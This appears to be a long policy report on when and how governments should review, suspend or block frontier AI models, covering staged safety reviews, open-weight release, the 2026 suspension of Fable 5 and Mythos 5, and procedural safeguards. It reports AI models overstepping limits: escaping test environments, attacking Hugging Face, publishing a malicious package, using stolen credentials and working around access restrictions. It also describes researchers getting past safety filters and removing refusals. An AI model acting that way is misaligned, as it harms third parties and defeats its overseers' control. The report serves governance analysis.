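A model can act on computers while it is still being trained. In reinforcement learning, the later part of training, it practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and many of those tasks involve running code. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

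### Harm from testing and internal use

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full hacking ability, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The models also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

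California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

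Anthropic's models reached real systems through a simpler failure. The company had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public library of Python code. In the hour or so it was online, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that company to go further into its systems. In another case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real.

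In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported milder cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

A review of only the released product would not have prevented any of these incidents. It might not have uncovered them either, since Anthropic did not find one January incident until August, and its own pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. A reviewer could also have had good reason to approve the public product, because Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened in the first three incidents.

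Some models never reach a release review. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the research model that scanned those 9,000 targets was not intended for general release. In August Anthropic described another unreleased model, Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and other work, and that the company had no plan to release it.

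Release still needs its own review, because it multiplies the number of people who can exploit a fault. It is also the natural time to find weak filters like those AISI helped OpenAI fix in ChatGPT. But adding earlier reviews carries a risk, because it means more testing with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 test runs. A government that orders more tests should therefore check the test environment before testing the model.

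### Limited access

Developers often give a model to selected customers after internal use and before general release. The developer knows who these users are and can end their access, so it can learn from real use at less risk. Executive Order 14409 places its voluntary review just before this limited release.

The same model may need different reviews for different users. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model in two configurations. Fable 5 has extra safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and goes to a few trusted partners. A reviewer of Fable 5 has to find out whether its filters withstand attacks from strangers. A reviewer of Mythos 5 has to decide whether the partners are trustworthy and can protect their accounts.

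A law that applied only to general release would not have covered Mythos Preview in April 2026, when Anthropic was using it heavily and offering it to certain customers. EU law probably would cover such a model, because it treats a product as on the market once a company supplies it commercially, even if only to a few customers or free of charge.

### OpenAI's staged review

OpenAI has since adopted a version of staged review, which it set out on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before the model moves from research to employee use, and another before it is released to outsiders.

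During research, OpenAI trains its models in isolated environments without live internet access, and teams of its own models try to break out of them. Monitors track everything the most capable models do, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Before employees can use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether the monitors would detect unintended behavior. Employees then use the model, which has access to the internet and company systems. The release review draws on alerts from this internal use, further tests and the work of outside testers.

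These rules go well beyond the company's earlier policy. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required developers to contain a model's risks during development, regardless of release plans, only if the model reached the "Critical" level of capability. For models at the lower "High" level, it focused on deployment. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might be Critical in cybersecurity.

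A review before internal use cannot find every fault. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, built for long tasks, that a limited group of staff had begun to use. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring access for some staff. A small, closely watched trial inside the company is a sensible way to find such faults, provided somebody can stop it quickly.

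The main weakness is that OpenAI judges itself, under rules it can change whenever it likes. Under the 2025 policy, an internal safety group makes recommendations that the company's leaders may reject, and a committee of the board oversees them. The process sometimes causes delays. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony from the committee's chair that it had formally requested delays twice.

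No law in force requires the same sequence of reviews, though California's SB 53 comes closest. It requires a large developer to have a framework explaining how it reviews risks and precautions when deciding to release a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company, but the developer sets its own standard. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to run lighter evaluations at points they choose during development, but the full report to the AI Office is due around the time the model goes on the market. China's filing rules do not cover purely internal use. California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which can punish a careless developer afterwards but do not require it to stop for review at a set point.

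### Changes after approval

An approval soon goes out of date if the model keeps changing. Anthropic reports that in a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and its successor, Mythos 5.1, about 30%. A reviewer who had tested only one version would have been badly wrong about the other.

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. If the Rotterdam company retrains its hiring software every year, as its original documentation said it would, it needs no new assessment. It does need one if it starts selling the software for choosing which employees to dismiss, because that changes the intended purpose.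 A customer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

The outcome is harder to determine when the supplier replaces the underlying language model with a newer one. The hiring software has the same purpose, but its accuracy and biases may have shifted, so the company has to test it again to find out whether the change is substantial.

For general-purpose models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines use compute. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the model described earlier, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25. The rule spares thousands of businesses that make small adjustments, but small adjustments can be dangerous. Training that 400-billion-parameter model on another 300 million tokens, the most that O'Brien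 and colleagues used when they tried to teach their filtered models about biological threats, would take

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^8) = 7.2 × 10^20 FLOP

This is about 1/17,000 of the threshold. Developers can also make models more capable with little extra training. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs".

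American medical device law handles updates more precisely. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had statutory power to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the updates it expects to make, how it will build and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release any update that stays within it without seeking approval again.

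For example, software might warn intensive-care nurses when a patient is about to deteriorate. Suppose the approved version catches 90% of crises and raises eight false alarms per patient per day. The plan would let the maker retrain it on new hospital data, as long as it still catches at least 90% and raises no more false alarms than before.

| Update | Result | What the maker may do |
|---|---|---|
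| Retrained on data from ten more hospitals | Catches 92%, with five false alarms | Release it under the plan |
| Retrained to reduce false alarms | Catches 88%, with three false alarms | Keep the old version or ask the FDA |
| Extended to children | The plan covers only adults | Ask the FDA |

Nurses might prefer the second update, since people learn to ignore a machine that constantly gives false alarms. But the FDA has to consider that trade-off, because the maker did not include it in the plan. A good plan also limits how many times the maker can attempt the test. If the test contains 200 crises, a version whose true detection rate is only 88% has about a one in five chance of catching the 180 it needs to pass. Repeated attempts therefore make a lucky pass likely, as with China's refusal test.

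The EU's rule on planned changes is similar, but for hiring software, nobody outside the company has to approve the plan. Either method would be hard to apply to a whole frontier model. The intensive-care software has one purpose and a few agreed measures of success, while the most worrying result of a frontier update is an ability that nobody listed in the plan. A plan could still cover narrow changes, such as stricter filters, and leave new tools or large gains in capability for a fresh review.

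### Open-weight release

Publishing a model's weights is the one step that the developer cannot reverse, and later corrections reach only those who choose to install them. A simple calculation shows how much this matters:

expected harm = chance of a serious fault × harm per day × days the faulty model stays in use

Suppose there is a 5% chance of a fault that would cause $1 million of damage a day. If the developer withdraws a hosted model after 20 days, the expected harm is $1 million. If attackers can use a downloaded copy for two years, the expected harm is $36.5 million. The same evidence about the model might therefore justify a hosted release but not a downloadable one.

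Technical safeguards are also much weaker once the weights are public. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed most of the refusals from a 13-billion-parameter Meta model for less than $200, without noticeably reducing its abilities. A reviewer should therefore test the version that a capable attacker could make. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI did this by training the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The company concluded that even this version fell short of its High level.

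There are good arguments against being too strict with open models. Outsiders can examine an open model without the developer's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and academic researchers often have no other way to study how a model works inside. Open models also let a hospital keep patient records on its own machines and give customers an alternative to a few large suppliers. A strict rule could protect those suppliers from competition while doing little to stop foreign developers.

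*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argues that the relevant question is how much risk a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This is a strong argument for allowing most open releases, but not for allowing the first release that offers a dangerous ability. Two developers could also each use the argument to justify their own release by pointing to the other's planned release.

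Governments could reserve the stricter decision for models noticeably more capable than those anyone can already download. The developer could first offer such a model through its own servers, then publish the weights some months later if the hosted version had caused no serious trouble and tests of a deliberately altered copy were reassuring. Z.ai's delay in publishing GLM-5.3 was a small step in this direction. During the wait, open developers would lose some of their market and researchers would have to rely on the company for access, but the developer could still keep the weights private if testers found a serious fault.

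## Temporary blocking orders

A blocking order suspends an AI system's release, use or availability, usually before officials have finished investigating. It lets the government make a decision that would otherwise be left to the developer. A developer that finds a serious fault in a hosted model can switch the model off within hours, but it may not want to because it would lose income or because it thinks the fault is minor.

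An order's legal basis, such as privacy law or export law, limits which harms it can address. Its trigger is the event that prompts officials to act. The order may be directed at the developer, an app store or a country's internet providers, and it may apply in one country or worldwide. Some orders have a fixed end date, but most last until the company meets certain conditions, which officials may or may not publish.

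Orders also differ in how they are technically enforced. A developer can turn off its servers or refuse connections from one country. An app store can stop offering downloads, and an internet provider can stop directing its customers to a website. Users can get around all of these measures except turning off the servers.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had filters to stop people using it for hacking. Within three days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around some of the filters. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

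Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that at 1 p.m. the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information but did not agree to withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

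The order was an "is informed" letter. Exporters normally check whether their product is on a published list of controlled goods. With this kind of letter, the department privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

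The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. It applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a customer in Lyon, a Canadian student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign engineers.

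Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds cited in the letter. The first is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department had never used this power, according to an expert cited in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The second is a regulation on exports that could reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers dispute whether either ground covers answering a customer's question over the internet.

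The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. Reddie adds that a total shutdown may have served a political purpose.

### What the bypass allowed

Nobody disputes that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's filters. The dispute is over how much this would have helped an attacker.

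According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers got the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If this is right, the bypass gave hackers nothing they could not already get from other models.

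Administration officials described a much more serious problem. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A White House official said the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

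The public evidence favours Anthropic. It named the models it had compared, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the tests. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The administration has published no test results to support its stronger claim, and the public knows of the NSA's involvement only through an unnamed official. But Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and its tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report. The same bypass might have achieved more against a different target.

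CAISI's role is unclear. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The two accounts, neither of which comes from CAISI, are compatible if CAISI was worried about the model's underlying ability, or if it tested the old safeguards only after the order.

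The two sides also disagreed about what should trigger an order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that every model on the market has narrow weaknesses of this kind, so recalling models over a single weakness would stop nearly all new releases. This is a good argument against treating every bypass alike, but it is weaker if the model behind the filters is far more dangerous than its competitors, because even a narrow weakness could then matter.

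Anthropic has since been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging a bypass. The draft scores a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily people can learn of it. A government could use such a scale to set a threshold for blocking orders. It would not have settled the June dispute, though, because the two sides would have given Amazon's finding very different scores on the first criterion.

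### How the suspension ended

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick could change the list "at any time". Fable 5, which had the stronger safeguards, remained unavailable, presumably because anyone could sign up for it.

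Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

An attacker can keep trying, though. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says even when the filter fails, the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts would give its monitoring more chances to identify the person. The filter fixed the weakness Amazon reported, but the next weakness could still be harmful.

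The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after about 18 days offline. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

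Although the order concerned one weakness in one product, Anthropic also announced that it would give officials earlier access to future models that advance the frontier, assign staff to help government testers, and provide computing power for their research. The order may have influenced other companies too. Kessler told the committee that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path in Executive Order 14409.

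The public still doesn't know what standard Fable 5 had to meet before the government would lift the order, what the new protocols require, or how officials chose the approved organisations. Without knowing the standard, another developer can't tell what would get its model blocked or how to get the block lifted.

### Orders under other laws

Other governments had already blocked AI services, mostly under privacy law.

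At the end of March 2023, after a leak exposed some ChatGPT users' data, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by cutting off Italian users. In April the authority published a list of conditions with deadlines. OpenAI restored access once it had met the most urgent ones, such as explaining how it used personal data and letting people object to that use, and it had until September to introduce a full age check.

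The same authority had less success with DeepSeek in January 2025. When questioned, DeepSeek said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, with no end date. South Korea's privacy regulator got more cooperation a few weeks later, when DeepSeek agreed to suspend new downloads of its app. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

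Brazil's 2024 order stopped Meta from training AI on the personal data of Brazilian users, including their public posts. The fine for not complying was 50,000 reais a day, a tiny amount for Meta, but the company complied and also withdrew some AI features from Brazil.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia's regulator had first sent notices to xAI and its social network, X, but decided that their replies relied too heavily on users reporting abuse.

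| Order | Trigger | Duration | Conditions for lifting | Later court rulings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | A data leak, unclear legal grounds for training on personal data, no age check | About four weeks | Published list covering privacy notices, objections and age checks | In March 2026 a Rome court annulled a €15 million fine from the same investigation |
| Brazil, Meta's AI training, 2024 | Use of personal data, including children's, without adequate notice | About two months | Clear notices, an easier way to object, no use of minors' data | None known |
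| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Inadequate answers about data collection | No end date | None published | None known |
| South Korea, DeepSeek downloads, 2025 | Doubts about how the app handled and shared data | About ten weeks | Changes to bring its privacy practices into line with Korean law | None known |
| Indonesia, Grok, 2026 | Sexual images of real people without consent | About three weeks | Written commitments from X, with further monitoring | None known |
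| Malaysia, Grok, 2026 | Sexual images of real people without consent | 12 days | New safeguards that satisfied the regulator | None known |
| United States, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A bypass of Fable 5's filters | About 18 days | Commitments on security and future models | None known, though a customer sued in June |

The evidence was simpler in most of these cases than in Anthropic's, where the Commerce Department had to predict what foreign intelligence services might do with a bypass and how much damage would follow. A privacy regulator can read a company's privacy notice and see that something is missing, and anyone could look at the images Grok produced. But privacy law is of little use against a model that helps with hacking and handles its users' data properly.

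### The European procedure

Article 79 of the EU's AI Act sets out a procedure specifically for AI systems. Suppose that in 2028 the Dutch authority suspects the Rotterdam company's hiring software discriminates against women. The authority first evaluates whether the software complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and sets a deadline of no more than 15 working days.

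If the company fails to act in time, the authority can provisionally ban or restrict the software in the Netherlands. It must then notify the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the law treats the measure as justified, and the other states must take matching measures on their own markets.

If another state objects, the Commission consults the Dutch authority and the company, and must decide within six months of the original notification. If it sides with the Dutch, every member state must restrict the software; otherwise, the Dutch must lift their measure. For practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, the limits are 30 days for objections and 60 days for the decision.

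A Dutch ban could therefore begin about three weeks after the evaluation, while a ban across the EU could take several more months. These delays are reasonable for hiring software, whose harm builds up gradually, and they prevent one country from closing the whole market by mistake. They are too long for a tool that criminals are already using. National privacy authorities can act much faster under data protection law, as Italy did with ChatGPT.

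The procedure took effect in August 2026, but for now it mainly covers banned practices and transparency duties, because the high-risk requirements do not apply yet. Under Article 82, an authority can order changes even to a system that has passed its assessment and complies with the Act, if the system still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 93 allows the Commission, through its AI Office, to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to meet its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article's term is "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one.

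The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue. If the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. The Fable 5 dispute ended in much the same way, except that the European commitments would be part of a formal decision. Article 93 sets no maximum duration, so a restriction meant to be temporary could last indefinitely. The Commission is not publicly known to have restricted or recalled a model under Article 93.

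### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no equivalent law for AI. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create one, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) links the bill to the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face that month. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

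The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer AI through a hosted service and earn at least $500 million a year from it. It would apply only to systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. These companies would have to be able to stop a system from answering, cut off particular users and shut the whole system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

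The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use these abilities after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such an incident could be a system resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or pursuing a goal nobody intended. It could also be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. The order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to keep the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check. Disobeying could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

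A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill sets no maximum duration for an order.

The emergency power would probably not have covered Fable 5. Amazon's researchers made the model do something it should have refused, but the model did not resist anyone's control or cause damage on that scale. The bill might also not cover the attack that prompted it, because the definition of an incident excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that its models were in a test at the time, and the government could reply that the test ended when the models broke out. The bill should specify whether the exclusion still applies after a model breaks out of a test.

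### How well blocking works

Companies that run their own models can comply quickly. Anthropic turned off two models within five hours of receiving the letter, and OpenAI cut off Italy within about a day. Both had customers or staff to protect in the country that gave the order. DeepSeek had much less to lose in Italy, and it denied that the law applied to it.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where officials can control a physical chokepoint. That claim is too sweeping for a hosted model, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint. But quick compliance does not mean the order reduced the danger. If other models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic says, attackers could switch to one of them. If the administration was right, the order took away a tool that attackers could not replace.

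Users can often evade a block that applies only to one country by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries after Italy's order. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing blocks rose at the same time, which probably explains at least part of the recovery. In Indonesia and Malaysia, people could still reach Grok through X, which neither government had blocked.

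A block can be useful even if it is easy to evade. Italy wanted OpenAI to change its practices, and losing a whole country's ordinary customers was enough to make it do so. Evasion matters much more if officials want to keep a dangerous tool from a few determined people, who are the most likely to use a VPN.

Blocking orders are weakest against downloaded models, since no order can recall the copies. Italy's order did not affect the copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models on other computers. This hardly mattered for privacy, since someone who runs a model on their own machine sends no data to DeepSeek, but it would matter a great deal if the model had dangerous hacking capabilities.

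A block mostly harms the people who obey it. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes AI tools for lawyers, sued over the June order. TechSpot reports that the company says every day without Fable 5 is eroding its ability to survive. This may be an exaggeration, since the model had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models still worked. But switching takes effort. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for every internal tool that might call the blocked models automatically, and to check any replacement against their own rules and promises to customers. If a hospital or bank had relied on Fable 5 for a year, a shutdown with five hours' notice could have done real damage.

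Foreign governments and businesses also learned that Washington could cut off their access. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called this a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The June order also took Mythos 5 away from the partners who were using it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, so for two weeks it may have weakened the defences it was meant to protect.

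A narrower order could avoid some of this harm. The AI Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider lesser measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. In June the government could have asked Anthropic to send every request related to computer security to Opus 4.8 and leave the rest of Fable 5 running. But this depends on filters recognising such requests, and Amazon's researchers had got past those filters. Officials who thought the danger was grave therefore had some reason to want the whole model offline at first. That reason weakened once testers had examined the bypass, and it does not explain why Fable 5 had to stay offline for 18 days.

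## Procedural safeguards

The June order took two models away from every user within five hours. A power that fast can stop a dangerous product, but officials can also use it by mistake, or to punish a company they dislike. Procedural safeguards, the legal protections for those subject to a decision, make such abuses harder. They don't settle how much risk is acceptable. A fair regime for approving or blocking models needs at least these ten:

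| Safeguard | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Authority in statute | Officials claim a power that no legislature gave them |
| Published criteria | Developers can't tell what the law requires, and officials can change the test from one company to the next |
| Notice | A company learns of a decision only when it takes effect |
| Reasons | Nobody can see whether the decision rests on an error |
| A chance to answer | Officials hear only one side's evidence |
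| A deadline | A review turns into a ban through delay |
| Proportionality | An order covers far more people or products than the danger requires |
| Independent appeal | The officials who made a mistake decide whether it was one |
| Expiry unless renewed | An emergency measure outlasts the emergency |
| Protection of secrets | Rivals get trade secrets, or attackers get a description of the weakness |

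### What EU law provides

The EU's AI Act includes most of these safeguards. Article 94 gives developers of general-purpose models the rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, and Article 79 does the same for companies facing national orders against AI systems. Under Article 18, the authority must state the exact grounds for a measure, tell the company how to appeal and by when, and normally give it at least ten working days to respond beforehand. In an urgent case the authority can act first, but it must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

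Under Article 78, authorities and notified bodies must protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to protect trade secrets has exceptions, such as when someone reveals a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest.

A developer has two months to challenge a Commission decision at the EU's General Court, while a company in Rotterdam would challenge an order from a Dutch authority in the Dutch courts. A Commission decision stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it. A full judgment usually takes more than a year, which is most of a frontier model's commercial life.

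Article 93, which has no time limit, is less protective. EU courts review only acts with binding legal effects, and Article 93 provides only for a "request" to restrict a model. A court would probably treat the request as binding because ignoring it can lead to a fine, but no court has ruled on this yet.

### American law and the export exemption

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 gives companies similar protection against most American agencies. An agency that wants a new general rule must normally publish a draft and consider comments. Before it suspends a licence, it must give the holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless the holder broke the rules wilfully or public safety requires faster action. Courts can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority.

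Section 4821 of Title 50 of the US Code exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The usual justification is that export control decisions depend on intelligence and affect foreign relations, which judges are poorly placed to assess.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* sets out the remaining option, an internal appeal. A company has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who heads the bureau. The under secretary must give written reasons but need only decide "within a reasonable time", and the order stays in force unless the under secretary suspends it. In June the under secretary was Jeffrey Kessler, who reports to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick had sent the letter, so Anthropic would have had to ask Kessler to overrule his superior.

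Courts can still hear claims that an export order violates the Constitution or goes beyond the statute. Claims that an order goes beyond the statute rarely succeed, and in 2025 the Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass". The government may show classified evidence to the judge without showing it to the company.

A president can't create a licensing system by executive order alone. An order can tell agencies how to use powers they already have, but new duties for private companies have to come from Congress. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly stop an AI model permit scheme that had no plausible basis in statute. Mark and Scher's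 *Governing AI R&D* (2025) also concludes that Congress would have to act, because courts expect clear authorisation for agency decisions of great economic and political importance.

This argument is sound, but it protects developers less than it seems to. Executive Order 14409 disclaimed any licensing requirement, and ten days later the administration imposed one on Anthropic under export law.

### Whether licensing a model restricts speech

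The First Amendment bars Congress from violating freedom of speech. Courts are most suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Whether requiring a licence to release a model is a prior restraint depends partly on whether the model's code, weights or output count as speech.

The closest precedent began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program that export rules treated as a weapon. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that source code, the version programmers read, was speech, and that the export licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision, so the ruling is not binding.

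Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They think it also protects what people write with a model's help, though the model has no speech rights of its own.

Developers' best argument is that millions of people now use models to write and find information. A developer decides through training what its model will discuss and how, much as an editor does. Requiring a licence delays all this expression at once, and officials who can withhold the licence can demand political changes in return for granting it. The Center for American Progress fears this, citing Trump's order against "woke AI" and his officials' attempts to punish critics.

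The government's best argument is that weights operate a machine. Nobody reads 400 billion numbers, and regulators certify the software in an aircraft's autopilot without raising free speech questions. A rule about a model's ability to break into a hospital's network targets what the software does, not an idea it expresses, so courts should apply the more lenient test for rules that restrict speech only incidentally. A federal appeals court took this approach in 2001 when it upheld an order against distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, although it accepted that the program was partly speech.

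The government's argument is strong for a test like AISI's cyber range, where an agent either takes over a network or doesn't. It is weaker for a review that grades written answers about viruses, and it would fail for anything like China's question banks on politics and history.

If a licence does judge speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) sets the procedures it must follow. Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors, who admitted they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the scheme lacked three safeguards. The censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected, any ban before the court rules must be brief and of fixed length, and the court must decide promptly.

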